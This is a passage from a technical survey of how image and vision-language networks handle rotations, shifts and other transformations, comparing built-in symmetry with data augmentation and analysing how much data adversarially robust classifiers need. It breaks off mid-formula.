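Photographers and dataset builders also leave gaps in the poses that ordinary training data show, though not on purpose. Studies from the late 2010s found that standard networks failed on small changes of position. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) tilted pictures by up to 30 degrees and moved them by up to about 10% of their width or height. They tried 775 combinations of tilt and shift on each picture, looking for any that made the network err. Accuracy under this search fell from 99% to 26% on MNIST, from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10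 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet. Random tilts and shifts lowered accuracy less, by up to 30 points.

Adding randomly tilted and shifted copies to the training set largely solved the problem on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet it gave little protection against the worst combination of tilt and shift. Engstrom and colleagues' best ImageNet network was 56% accurate when they searched for that worst combination, compared with 34% for a network trained on random copies. They trained it on the most harmful of ten random versions of each picture, and took a vote among its predictions for several altered copies of each test picture.

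Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, shrank ImageNet pictures, placed them on a black background and moved them by one pixel. For some networks, this changed the top answer almost 30% of the time. This is surprising because convolutional networks apply the same filters everywhere, so one might expect them to give a shifted picture the same answer.

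This happens partly because most convolutional networks skip positions to save computing time. Suppose a filter responds only when an eye is exactly at its centre, and the network keeps every second response. The network then detects the eye at even positions and misses it at odd ones. Several such layers in a row make the problem worse. In one tested network, they keep one position in 60 in each direction, so exact invariance holds for only one shift in 3,600. Blurring the responses before skipping helps, but a one-pixel shift still changed the answer about 15% of the time in the shrunken pictures.

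The networks had also trained on randomly placed crops of every picture, so they could have learned from the data to ignore shifts. Azulay and Weiss found that they had done so only for typical pictures. Almost all of ImageNet's pictures of Tibetan terriers, for example, are centred close-ups of the dog's face. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the answer when a test picture closely resembled training pictures, but it changed the answer nearly 30% of the time for the least typical pictures, even when the researchers cropped them in the same way as in training. As with the missing digits, invariance weakened further from the training examples.

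### From common classes to rare ones

In *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) ran the experiment closest to the digit experiment, but with a more realistic kind of gap. They used Kuzushiji-49, a set of handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes, and rotated each training picture once by a random angle. They then removed pictures until the largest class had 4,828 examples and the smallest had 5, so the common characters appeared at practically every angle and the rarest at only a few.

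The researchers measured invariance by rotating new test pictures and recording how much the network's probabilities for the 49 classes changed. The probabilities were fairly stable for common characters and changed more the rarer the class was. Changing the background brightness or stroke thickness gave the same pattern. Showing the rare characters more often during training reduced the difference but did not remove it, presumably because repeating the same five pictures adds no new angles.

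Rare classes have fewer original pictures and fewer angles, and either shortage could cause the problem. Zhou and colleagues therefore built datasets in which every class had the same number of originals and only the number of altered copies varied. The trend persisted, so the problem comes mainly from too little variety in the transformations.

The dataset contains the information needed to fix this, since the common classes show what a change of background looks like. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate network to imitate such changes without giving it the class labels, and used it to alter pictures of rare characters. The classifier then became more invariant on the rare classes. So a system can apply a transformation learned from common classes to rare ones if it has a component built for that purpose. Zhou and colleagues did not attempt this for rotation, because they knew of no network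 of this type that had learned to rotate pictures.

### Objects in unusual poses

Rotating a flat picture only rearranges its pixels, but turning a solid object hides some parts and reveals others. In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) found that very large networks trained on hundreds of millions of pictures or more were quite robust to such turns. EfficientNet, the best of them, failed on 14.5% of random poses.

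*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested networks and people on images of 51 everyday objects, rendered without a background in upright and unusual poses. Both had to choose between two names for each image.

| Viewer | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
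| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image networks (average) | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

One of the five image networks was trained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures and still scored only 70.1% on the unusual poses. These figures exaggerate the networks' weakness, because EfficientNet had mislabelled almost half of the unusual poses, and the wrong answer choices came from its guesses. On the poses that EfficientNet had labelled correctly, the five networks averaged 80%, while people were still nearly perfect.

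People need time to recognise a turned object, which suggests that they process the image further after the first glance. With only 40 milliseconds, they were about as inaccurate as the networks, though they made different mistakes. Gemini matched people on this test in 2024. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that it may have compared the picture with each of the two names, as a person can, or been trained on different data. Outsiders cannot check whether those data included objects in such poses, so its score doesn't show that it had learned rotation as a general rule.

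### What newer models know about rotation

Later studies tested whether vision-language models can recognise the rotation itself. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) showed models two pictures and asked whether rotating the first would give the second. The table gives the share of true rotations that each of two models recognised.

| Pictures | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
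|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 99.0% | 85.3% |
| Sketches of objects | 84.8% | 73.2% |
| Characters from 50 scripts | 70.2% | 55.1% |
| Printed English letters | 53.4% | 78.6% |
| Handwritten English letters | 39.1% | 37.0% |

If the models had a general way to compare shapes under rotation, it should work on letters as well as on photographs. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the models instead rely on recognising familiar content. The difference between photographs and sketches fits that explanation, since both show the same seven kinds of object at the same angles. The results for letters fit it less well, because both models did worse on handwritten English than on a collection that includes many obscure scripts. The models also tended to answer "no" when uncertain and rarely accepted a false rotation, which may explain part of the low scores.

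Other tests show a similar limit. In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), nine open models detected that an object had turned in 84.2% of cases, but chose the right range for the angle in only 39.2%. Guessing gives 33.3%, and people scored 88.9%. Proprietary models scored higher but showed the same pattern. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) used pictures that can mean something different upside down. Models could recognise the turned picture when they saw it, but could not reliably predict it from the original.

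Changes of viewpoint are harder still. *4MT-VLM* (2026) asked models to pick a scene they had already seen from four options. GPT-5.6 Luna was always right when the viewpoint stayed the same, but only 31% of the time when it moved by 45 degrees or more. Some of the difficulty came from the similarity of the options. When the wrong options differed more from the right one, GPT-5.6 Luna's score rose from 31% to 55%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's rose from 39% to 85%.

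These tests mostly measure whether a model can determine what a rotation does, which is closer to equivariance than to invariance. A model may classify a chair correctly in any pose without being able to estimate how far the chair has turned. None of the tests controls which poses were in the models' training data, so they cannot show whether a model would handle a pose missing from that data, such as the upright digit.

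### Turbulence shows its patterns at many angles

Training on more data, without adding rotated copies, sometimes makes a network more equivariant. McConkey, Balla and colleagues (2026), in *Turbulence teaches equivariance to neural networks*, found this in simulations of turbulent flow between two walls. They trained convolutional networks to reconstruct a detailed map of the flow's velocity from one with a quarter of the resolution in each direction. The laws of fluid motion have no preferred direction, so rotating the input should rotate the output in the same way.

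The equivariance error of a network f is the difference between f(g·x) and g·f(x), averaged over the 24 rotations g that map a cube onto itself. This error fell as the number of training samples grew, and it fell faster for networks trained on data from the middle of the channel than for those trained on data from near a wall. Swirls in the middle of the channel are oriented in many directions, while the wall forces the flow near it into a few preferred ones.

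Errors in different parts of the flow are not directly comparable, but McConkey and colleagues also tested each network on the other's region. Near the wall, the network trained there had an equivariance error of 0.017, and the network trained in the middle had an error of 0.008. In the middle, their errors were 0.0085 and 0.0034, respectively. So the network trained on more varied orientations was more equivariant in both regions.

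This is consistent with the failure on digits, because the digit experiment removes one pose of one class completely, and more handwriting from the same source will never supply it. The other nine digits do appear upright, so every upright picture in the training set is labeled as a different digit. In turbulence, the same physical law applies to every swirl, and no pattern belongs to a separate class with its own missing angle. Each new sample is likely to contain familiar local patterns at new angles, so more data fill in the missing orientations, much as extra angles did for the digits.

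Even in the middle of the channel, 1,500 samples did not cover all orientations. Adding rotated copies reduced the equivariance error there by about 40%, from 0.0034 to 0.0020. Near the wall, where the flow contains fewer orientations, the copies reduced it by about two-thirds, from 0.017 to 0.0055.

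## Is it better to build a symmetry into the model or to add transformed examples to the data?

Perin and Deny's networks did not recognise an upright 5, although the other nine digits appeared in training at every angle. An engineer who knows that rotation leaves the label unchanged can add rotated copies to the training set, as McConkey and colleagues did for turbulence, or choose a model that always gives the same output for a picture and its rotated copy. Adding copies works with any network, while building in the symmetry guarantees it but usually needs specialised and slower software.

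### Three ways to handle a rotated picture

A microscope image of tissue has no right way up. Rotating it by 90 degrees makes its vertical edges horizontal, so a filter that responds to vertical edges in an ordinary convolutional layer will now miss them.

An equivariant layer applies each filter in all four orientations. If the four responses at one spot are 9, 2, 0 and 1, then after the quarter turn the layer computes 1, 9, 2 and 0 at the spot's new position, which are the same numbers in a shifted order. Later layers preserve this pattern, and the last one averages over positions and orientations. The average here is 3 before and after the turn, so the label cannot change, whatever values the weights have. The four orientations share one set of weights, so the layer has no extra weights to learn, but each filter takes four times as much calculation.

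Augmentation leaves the network's architecture unchanged. Each time a training image comes up, a program rotates it by a random multiple of 90 degrees and keeps its label. The deployed network processes a rotated tissue image with the same weights as any other image, and labels it correctly only if it learned to do so in training.

Canonicalisation turns an image to a standard pose before an ordinary network processes it. *Local Scale Equivariance with Latent Deep Equilibrium Canonicalizer* (Rahman, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the general method.

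1. A function h estimates how the picture x is turned.
2. A program undoes that turn and gives the result to the network.
3. If the output should turn with the picture, as a mask should, the program turns it back.

One way to build in rotation symmetry is to estimate each picture's pose and undo it before the picture reaches the network. This works if turning the picture changes the estimate by the same turn, so that h(g·x) = g·h(x), where h(x) is the estimated pose of picture x and g is the turn. The original and the turned copy then reach the network as the same picture. One simple rule is to turn every picture until its brightest quarter is at the top left. But if two quarters are almost equally bright, a tiny change to the pixels can change which one is brightest, and the network then receives a very different input.

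Quarter turns move each pixel exactly onto another pixel, but a 10-degree turn requires a program to estimate brightness between pixels. The guarantees of equivariant layers and canonicalisation then become approximate.

### How much data a symmetry can save

Suppose tissue pictures come in 4,000 equally common types, which form 1,000 groups of four. Quarter turns convert the types in a group into one another, and all four have the same label. A learner that ignores this symmetry can label a type only after seeing an example of it, so after 1,000 random pictures it can label about 22% of new ones (1 − e^(−1,000/4,000)). A learner that uses the symmetry needs only one example from each group, so after 1,000 pictures it can label about 63% (1 − e^(−1)). Without the symmetry, a learner would need 4,000 pictures to reach 63%.

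Behrooz Tahmasebi and Stefanie Jegelka proved in 2023 that kernel regression, which predicts from similarities to the training examples, can gain in the same way. A finite group of transformations can multiply the effective number of examples by up to the size of the group. A continuous group, such as rotation by any angle, has infinitely many members and mainly reduces the number of dimensions in which the inputs vary. Covering three dimensions with ten steps in each takes 1,000 examples, but only 100 if one of the dimensions is just rotation. With 100 steps in each dimension, the saving is a factor of 100 instead of 10.

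Bryn Elesedy and Sheheryar Zaidi showed in 2021 why symmetric models make smaller errors. Suppose the correct output is 1 for all four transformed versions of a picture, and a model returns 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.8. Its mean squared error is 0.125. If we replace each output with their average, 0.7, the error falls to 0.09. The reduction of 0.035 equals the variance of the four outputs, so averaging lowers the error whenever the outputs differ.

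These gains require that all versions of an input have the same correct output and be equally common in use. If every tissue picture were in the pose for which the model returned 0.9, the squared error would be 0.01, and averaging would raise it to 0.09. The gain is also smaller for pictures that look the same when rotated, such as one of a perfectly round cell.

The theory compares a symmetric learner with one that ignores the symmetry, but a learner trained on augmented data does not ignore it. Rotating 1,000 pictures into all four orientations gives a network 4,000 correctly labelled examples, and in the toy case those cover the same 63% of types. The practical question is therefore how much computation an ordinary network needs to learn from the copies what is built into an equivariant one.

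### Comparisons at equal cost

In *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) studied this question using simulated collisions. Each scene contains three to ten rigid objects, represented as triangle meshes. The network receives the meshes at two moments and predicts them at a third. The symmetry is exact because rotating, shifting or mirroring the whole scene, including the direction of gravity, changes the outcome in the same way.

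They compared a standard transformer with the Geometric Algebra Transformer, which has a similar structure but is equivariant to these changes. They trained both with budgets of between 10^16 and 10^19 arithmetic operations, and with so much data that no example had to repeat. The lowest loss for a budget C followed

standard: 1.03 / C^0.268

equivariant: 0.14 / C^0.236.

Across these budgets, the equivariant network's loss was about half the standard transformer's. The first formula implies that the standard transformer needs about 13 times as much compute to halve its loss.

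It is unclear whether the advantage would last at much larger budgets. According to the formulas, the ratio of the losses falls from 2.3 at the smallest budget to 1.8 at the largest, and the two curves would meet at around 10^27 operations. But the uncertainty ranges of the two exponents overlap, so the gap may not be closing. The largest language models of the time used about 10^25 operations, a million times the largest budget in this experiment.

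Brehmer and colleagues counted the operations that each design needs in principle, but two models with the same count could differ as much as tenfold in training time. The software for the equivariant network also used the hardware less efficiently. A tenfold slowdown would cancel most of a 13-fold advantage.

Another experiment used a fixed budget of 10^18 operations and varied the number of different scenes from about 370 to 37 million. Without augmentation, the standard transformer fell much further behind the equivariant network on small datasets. With augmentation, it matched the equivariant network, provided training went through each scene thousands of times. When training used each scene only once, the equivariant network kept its lead. Augmentation made no difference in that case because a transformed scene replaces the original instead of adding to it.

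Gerhartz, Lippmann and Hamprecht (2025), in *Equivariance by Local Canonicalization*, found a similar pattern on QM9, a dataset of small molecules and properties such as their energy levels. Their network predicts a set of axes for each atom and describes the atom's surroundings relative to them. It converts directions between sets of axes when it passes information between atoms, and the resulting network is exactly equivariant. They compared it with models that had no such axes and instead learned from transformed copies of the molecules. The equivariant models' error fell faster as the dataset grew, but the augmented models had lower error when data was scarce. The same group had earlier found this with a different design and dataset.

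Building in a symmetry showed its clearest advantage over augmentation when data were plentiful. Both results go against the usual advice to build it in when data are scarce, though doing so does help a great deal on small datasets compared with ignoring the symmetry. One plausible reason is that a network with few molecules to learn from is trained on each of them many times, in many orientations. With millions of examples, computing time may run out before the network has learned both the task and the symmetry.

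Developers of some large molecular models have nevertheless dropped built-in symmetry. AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's 2024 model of protein structure, relies on augmentation, and so does a 2023 model that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of molecules. Brehmer and colleagues report that neither team found a benefit from equivariant designs. *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging* (Huang, Flinth and Gerken, 2026) cites another report that models are considerably easier to scale up without built-in rotational symmetry.

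These decisions are weaker evidence than a controlled comparison, because the teams were trying to build the best model they could, not comparing two designs with the same number of operations. But the teams had to account for actual computing time, which the collision experiment leaves out. Speed also varies widely among equivariant designs. Gerhartz and colleagues' network ran four to five times faster than Equiformer, a widely used equivariant model, but was less accurate on all four molecular properties they tested.

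For an exact symmetry, building it into the model is better when data are plentiful and fast software exists for that design. Otherwise, augmentation is a reasonable default, especially if training will repeat the data many times anyway.

### Does augmentation produce the symmetry itself?

A network can label all four versions of every test picture correctly without being invariant in general. Artem Moskalev and colleagues argued in 2023 that the invariance a network learns from data differs from the invariance its structure guarantees. They found that learned invariance depends on the inputs and becomes unreliable when the inputs change.

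Theoretical results for augmentation are more favourable when the outputs of many networks are averaged. Jan Gerken and Pan Kessel, and separately Oskar Nordenfors and Axel Flinth, proved in 2024 that the average of infinitely many networks trained on fully augmented data is exactly equivariant. This follows from a symmetry in the training. Suppose that the random initial weights favour no orientation and that every training picture appears in all four orientations. Then a training run is as likely to produce a network that returns 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.8 for the four versions of a picture as one that returns 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. The same is true of the other shifts, so the average output over all runs is the same for all four versions.

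This argument also holds for pictures unlike the training data. It doesn't show that the shared answer is correct, and it applies to the average over networks, while most users run a single network.

Training hundreds of networks takes a lot of computation, so Huang and colleagues tested stochastic weight averaging as a substitute that takes less. Near the end of training, a network's weights keep moving around a good solution because each step uses a random batch of examples. Stochastic weight averaging saves the weights after each of the last passes through the data and averages them into a single network. They trained networks on pictures rotated by random quarter turns and measured how often the four orientations of a test picture received that picture's most common answer.

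| Dataset and network | Accuracy before averaging | Accuracy after | Same answer before | Same answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional network | 74.23% | 71.74% | 94.56% | 96.85% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 90.09% | 94.72% | 95.40% | 98.90% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 65.89% | 74.93% | 87.91% | 96.05% |
| ImageNet-100, vision transformer | 61.59% | 76.27% | 88.71% | 95.95% |

Even after full augmentation, the CIFAR-100 network's answer differed from its most common answer on about one in eight versions of an image. Averaging reduced this to about one in 25.

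The values in the last two columns can never be lower than accuracy, since correct answers agree with each other, so a network that merely becomes more accurate will also look more symmetric. Huang and colleagues therefore measured how much the outputs for the four versions differ, and compared the fall in this disagreement with the fall in ordinary loss. For the CIFAR-10 network, the loss fell from 0.407 to 0.220, while the disagreement fell from 0.083 to 0.009. They also tested rotations of molecules in nine settings. Accuracy rose in some and fell in others, with no clear pattern, but agreement improved in all nine.

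Weight averaging brings a single network closer to the symmetry that the theory predicts for an infinite ensemble. But the test inputs came from the same datasets as the training inputs, so the experiment does not settle Moskalev and colleagues' concern about unfamiliar inputs.

Augmentation also changes how a network processes pictures internally. Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026), in *SEIS*, compared the numbers that a layer computes for a picture and for a slightly rotated, shifted or resized copy. Their equivariance score is near 1 if a linear formula can convert one set of numbers into the other, and their invariance score is near 1 if the two sets also keep the same spatial arrangement. In the deep layers of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, augmentation raised the equivariance score from about 0.45 to 0.62 and the invariance score from about 0.28 to 0.41, leaving both well short of 1. These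 scores do not measure how often the network's labels change, because it can give both pictures the same label even when its internal numbers differ.

### Wrong symmetries and changes that are not symmetries

All three methods need someone to name the symmetry in advance, and a wrong choice can cause errors that more data would not fix. For example, a digit classifier that is invariant to half turns will confuse 6s with 9s. If every 9 were an exact half turn of some 6, and all ten digits were equally common, the classifier would mislabel at least a tenth of all digits.

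Augmentation is easier to limit than a built-in symmetry. An engineer can tilt the digits by at most 30 degrees, which keeps the labels correct. A flexible network trained on augmented data can also learn exceptions. If handwritten 9s have straighter tails than upside-down 6s, the network may still tell them apart, whereas an invariant network's structure prevents this.

Transformations can also be too large even when every label stays correct. In *The Geometry of Invariant Learning*, Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026) derived an upper limit on the gap between a model's error on its training data and on new data. The limit depends on how far the transformations can move an input. Larger moves make it harder for the model to memorise individual examples, but they also fill the training set with inputs that it will not meet in use, so mild transformations are usually the safest choice. Bouyahia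 and colleagues also review work that found augmentation can improve accuracy on some classes while lowering it on others, which average accuracy would hide.

Many of the changes that deployed models must handle are not symmetries in the mathematical sense, because nothing can undo them. Overexposure turns different bright shades into the same white, and a parked van hides whatever is behind it. Rahman and colleagues give the example of objects that change size separately, as when a dog walks towards the camera while the background stays the same. As the dog gets larger in the image, it may cover another object, and shrinking it again does not bring back the hidden pixels.

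They replaced this change with one that does form a group, in which the picture is stretched like a rubber sheet. Its parts can stretch or shrink by different amounts, but it can't tear or fold. Any such stretch can be undone, and two in a row make another. They then added a canonicalisation step for these stretches inside four existing image networks. On ImageNet, this improved both accuracy and the consistency of the answers when objects changed size. The guarantee covers only these stretches, so the gain on real changes of size had to be measured, as with any other method.

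Fog, sensor noise and most of the other corruptions in ImageNet-C do not form a symmetry group that could be built into the model. Augmentation still works for them in principle, but training on one corruption helps with some others more than with the rest.

### Does symmetry protect against adversarial attacks?

Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, report that building a symmetry into a network also makes its answers harder to change with small pixel perturbations. On CIFAR-10, they trained a ten-layer network whose convolutional layers were all equivariant to quarter turns, without using adversarial examples. Under a PGD attack that could change each pixel value by up to 0.03 of the brightness range, or about 8 of 256 levels, this network was 52.4% accurate. An ordinary network with adversarial training reached 54.0%.

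This would be a remarkable result, because standard training usually leaves almost no accuracy under such attacks. The theory behind it does not explain the size of the effect. Wang and colleagues prove that an equivariant network is equally sensitive to small changes in every rotated version of a picture, but that sensitivity could be high for all of them. They also prove that sensitivity can remain high for changes that do not follow the symmetry. With quarter turns, this includes every small perturbation, since a quarter turn usually changes a picture by far more than 8 levels.

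Building a symmetry into a model doesn't necessarily protect it from other perturbations. The toy cat-and-dog classifier adds half of a picture's pixel values and subtracts the rest. Suppose it adds the values near the centre and subtracts those near the edge, and a quarter turn leaves both regions unchanged. The classifier is then exactly invariant to quarter turns, but an adversary who changes every pixel value by 8 levels can still make it mislabel practically every cat.

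The experimental results are also inconsistent. A version of the network that used equivariant and ordinary layers in sequence had almost no accuracy under the stronger PGD attacks. The version with parallel branches for rotation and scale was the most robust of the five main designs on ordinary test pictures. But on pictures with corruptions such as fog or noise, and with a perturbation limit of 0.01, its accuracy averaged 3.0%, compared with 7.3% for the ordinary network.

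Wang and colleagues tested the networks with PGD and a one-step attack called FGSM. Misleading gradients can make a network look robust to both, as they did in Tramèr and Boneh's experiments. Until someone tests these networks with AutoAttack, which includes an attack that needs no gradients, the 52.4% is best read as an upper limit, and the true figure may be much lower.

Sandesh Kamath and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2021. They proved for a simple statistical model that there can be a trade-off between robustness to rotations and robustness to small pixel changes. In their experiments, equivariant networks became less robust to pixel attacks when trained with larger rotations, and networks trained against larger pixel attacks became less robust to rotation.

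By contrast, Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) proved in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* that, for transformation groups and unlimited data, there is no trade-off between accuracy on ordinary pictures and accuracy on their worst transformed versions. Their adversary may transform the picture, for example by rotating it, but cannot change individual pixels. If all versions of a picture have the same correct label, a classifier based on the full data distribution loses no accuracy by giving them all the same answer. This is compatible with Kamath and colleagues' result, which concerns a trade-off between two kinds of robustness rather than between robustness and ordinary accuracy.

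Yang and colleagues added a training penalty for differences between a network's outputs for a picture and for the transformed version it handled worst. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the error on such versions by a fifth without extra computation, and the networks did better than ones with built-in spatial equivariance. On SVHN, where the house numbers naturally appear at various angles, robust training also raised accuracy on untransformed pictures.

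An engineer can make a network robust to rotation without giving up accuracy, if rotation preserves the label. Robustness to pixel attacks needs separate training and tests. Rotations of a picture vary only in angle, whereas an attacker who changes the pixels of a 32×32 color image can vary it in 3,072 dimensions.

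## How much data would robustness to worst-case perturbations need?

Adversarial training works far better on the pictures a network has trained on than on new ones. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a CIFAR-10 network that withstood PGD attacks on nearly all of its training pictures but on only 47% of test pictures. It labelled about 87% of unaltered test pictures correctly, so it had learned the task, and only its robustness failed to carry over. Schmidt and colleagues asked whether a dataset large enough for ordinary accuracy is also large enough for robustness, as most researchers had assumed.

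### Two classes and a noisy template

The analysis starts with a problem simple enough to solve on paper. Every input x is a list of d numbers, and its label y is +1 or −1. The +1 class has a template θ, also a list of d numbers, and the −1 class has the template −θ. Each input is its class's template plus bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ on every number.

A linear classifier multiplies each number in the input x by a weight, adds up the results and outputs the sign of the sum, w·x. A simple way to learn the weights is to multiply each training example by its label, which makes every example a noisy copy of θ, and then average them.

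An attacker who may move every number by up to ε does the most harm by moving each one against the sign of its weight. This changes the sum by ε|wᵢ| for number i. The classifier therefore withstands every allowed attack on an example exactly when

y(w·x) > ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|).

Ordinary accuracy only requires the left side to be positive. Errors in the weights do little harm there because their effects on the sum mostly cancel. They don't cancel on the right side, where every weight counts at its absolute value, so the attacker gains from each weight that is large only because of noise.

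A colour picture 224 pixels wide and high has d = 150,528 values. Suppose every entry of the template is +1 or −1, ε is 1/4, and the noise is a third of the fourth root of d, or about 6.6. The noise is so much larger than the template that no single value is much help in identifying the class. With one training example, the sum for a new input averages 150,528 in the right direction, with a standard deviation of about 16,900. It has the wrong sign only if it falls nine standard deviations short, so ordinary accuracy is practically perfect. But the weights have an average size of 5.3, so the attacker can subtract 1/4 × 5.3 × 150,528, or about 199,400, which is more than the average sum.

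| Training examples | Average sum for a new input | Standard deviation | Most the attacker can subtract | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150,528 | 16,900 | 199,400 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 150,528 | 12,100 | 142,600 | 74% |
| 3 | 150,528 | 10,000 | 117,800 | 99.9% |

The same calculation gives the general rule. While noise dominates, the average size of a weight is about 0.8σ/√n after n examples. Each number contributes 1 to the average sum, so the classifier becomes robust once ε × 0.8σ/√n falls below 1, which means

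n > 0.64 ε²σ².

In the example, this gives 1.7. One example is enough for ordinary accuracy as long as σ² is well below √d, because the average sum is many standard deviations above zero. If σ² grows in proportion to √d, one example is still enough for ordinary accuracy, but the number needed for robustness grows like ε²√d. With 10,000 times as many numbers per input, averaging would need about 170 examples for robustness.

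### A limit for every learner

Averaging might be a poor way to learn, so Schmidt and colleagues also proved a limit that holds for every method. If the template is random, no learner can be robust with fewer than ε²√d / log d examples, up to a constant factor.

The proof uses the learner's best estimate of the template after n examples. If no entry of this estimate is larger than ε, the attacker can subtract the whole estimate from every +1 input and add it to every −1 input. Given the n examples, the two classes then have the same distribution, centred on zero, so any classifier learned from those examples is wrong half the time. The attack uses one fixed change for each class and does not depend on which classifier is in use.

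For inputs the size of a photograph, this limit is too weak to matter, since the constants from the proof put it at 0.03 examples for the case in the table. A better learner than averaging can manage with one example. It keeps only the roughly 7,600 numbers above 13 or below −13, whose signs are the most reliable, and weights them equally. By the same arithmetic as before, its robust accuracy is about 89%. So the theorem proves that the gap between ordinary and robust learning grows without bound as the dimension grows, but not that the gap is large for pictures. With 10,000 times as many numbers per input, the limit would rise to 1.6, and one example would provably be too few.

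Schmidt and colleagues give two reasons why learning from photographs might take less data than learning from templates with noise. The noise in real pictures may be smaller, or the learner may start with useful knowledge, such as the convolutional filters that most image networks have. They therefore also trained networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. On all three, reaching a given robust accuracy took significantly more pictures than reaching the same ordinary accuracy. On SVHN, which has over 600,000 training pictures, ordinary accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

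### Data that rounding can repair

A second problem in the same paper shows how much the answer depends on the kind of data. Here every number in an input is either +1 or −1. Suppose each input has 10,000 numbers, and each number has a 60% chance of matching the template for the input's class.

One training example again gives good ordinary accuracy. When its numbers are used as weights, a new input gives a sum of about 400 toward the correct label, with a standard deviation of about 100. But an attacker who can move every number in the input by 0.04 can reduce this sum by 400, which makes the classifier wrong about half the time. Even a linear classifier that uses the true template as its weights is wrong about half the time when the attacker can move every number by 0.2.

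The remedy is to round every number to +1 or −1, whichever is nearer, before classifying. An attacker who moves each number by less than 1 cannot change its sign, so rounding restores the original input. The classifier learned from a single example is then as accurate under attack as without an attack. A learner that rounds first therefore needs no more examples for robustness than for ordinary accuracy, while linear learners still need many more.

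Handwritten digits are nearly black and white, which may be why networks became robust on MNIST long before they did on CIFAR-10. When Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with a fixed thresholding step, the network needed significantly fewer training images to become robust. The same step made no noticeable difference on CIFAR-10, where the colours take many intermediate values. Building a correct fact about the data into a network can replace many training examples, as building in a symmetry can.

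### Extra data without labels

People usually have to label training pictures by hand, so needing more data seemed expensive. Yair Carmon and colleagues replied in 2019 that the extra data need no labels. In the example with 150,528 numbers, a classifier trained on one labelled example has almost perfect ordinary accuracy. It can therefore label two more examples, and averaging all three gives 99.9% robust accuracy.

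"Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness" tested this on CIFAR-10. An ordinary classifier trained on the labelled photographs assigned labels to 500,000 similar photographs from a larger collection, and a new network then went through adversarial training on both sets. RobustBench lists the network's robust accuracy as 59.53% under AutoAttack, with each pixel value changed by at most 8/255. The method depends on finding unlabelled pictures that belong to the same classes, and any mistakes the first classifier makes become wrong labels in the new network's training data.

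Other teams then replaced the photographs with pictures from generative models. By 2023, Zekai Wang and colleagues had reached 70.69% this way. The largest synthetic CIFAR-10 sets then had about 50 million pictures.

A generator trained on CIFAR-10 has no other photographs to draw on, so it is not obvious why its synthetic pictures should help. They would be useless in the template problem, where estimating the template from one example, generating a million new inputs around that estimate and averaging them would recover the same estimate, errors included. The gain on CIFAR-10 suggests that the original photographs contained more information about robust classification than adversarial training could extract directly. The generator's design probably also contributes useful assumptions about what pictures look like. Part of the data shortage therefore seems to come from how networks learn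 from the data they have.

### More data may need a larger model

A classifier resists small changes if its output varies slowly from one input to the next. Mathematicians measure this with the Lipschitz constant L, the largest change in output per unit of distance between two inputs. Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved in 2021 that a model can fit noisy data smoothly only if it has a great many parameters. If it has p parameters and fits n examples of dimension d so closely that it fits some of the noise in their labels, then, apart from constants and logarithms,

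L ≥ √(nd / p).

The model therefore needs about n × d parameters to keep L near 1, whereas n parameters are usually enough to fit n labels if smoothness doesn't matter.

The argument is a count of functions.

1. In high dimensions, a smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all random inputs. The chance that it departs from its average by a given amount on one of them is roughly e^(−d/L²).
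2. To match the noise in n labels, the function has to depart from its average on a large share of the n inputs, in directions that the noise determines. For any one function, the chance of this is roughly e^(−nd/L²).
3. A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p functions that differ noticeably from one another. For one of them to match the noise, p must be at least about nd/L², which is the inequality above.

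For CIFAR-10, n × d is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. If we ignore the constants, a network with 10 million parameters can't have an L below about 4. If we train the same network to fit 100 times as many pictures equally closely, the bound rises to about 40. More data can therefore make the network less smooth, which seems to contradict Schmidt and colleagues.

The two results are compatible, because Bubeck and Sellke's inequality applies only to models that fit the noise. A network that sees each of 100 million pictures once has little chance to memorise wrong labels, so extra data need not make it less smooth. The inequality gives only a lower bound, so it does not show that enlarging a network is enough to make it robust. In practice, it is a reason to enlarge the model along with the dataset.

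### A formula for adversarial training

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how much each of these quantities helps. They adversarially trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 pictures, and each network saw its pictures about once. They also varied how realistic the pictures were, as measured by the FID, a distance between two collections of pictures that would be 0 if the synthetic ones were statistically indistinguishable from real ones. Their best generator scored 1.65 and their worst 35.54.

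For N weights and D pictures, the loss on attacked test pictures closely followed

L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + B′ / D^0.23 + E′,

where L now stands for the loss, and B′ and E′ depend on the quality of the pictures:

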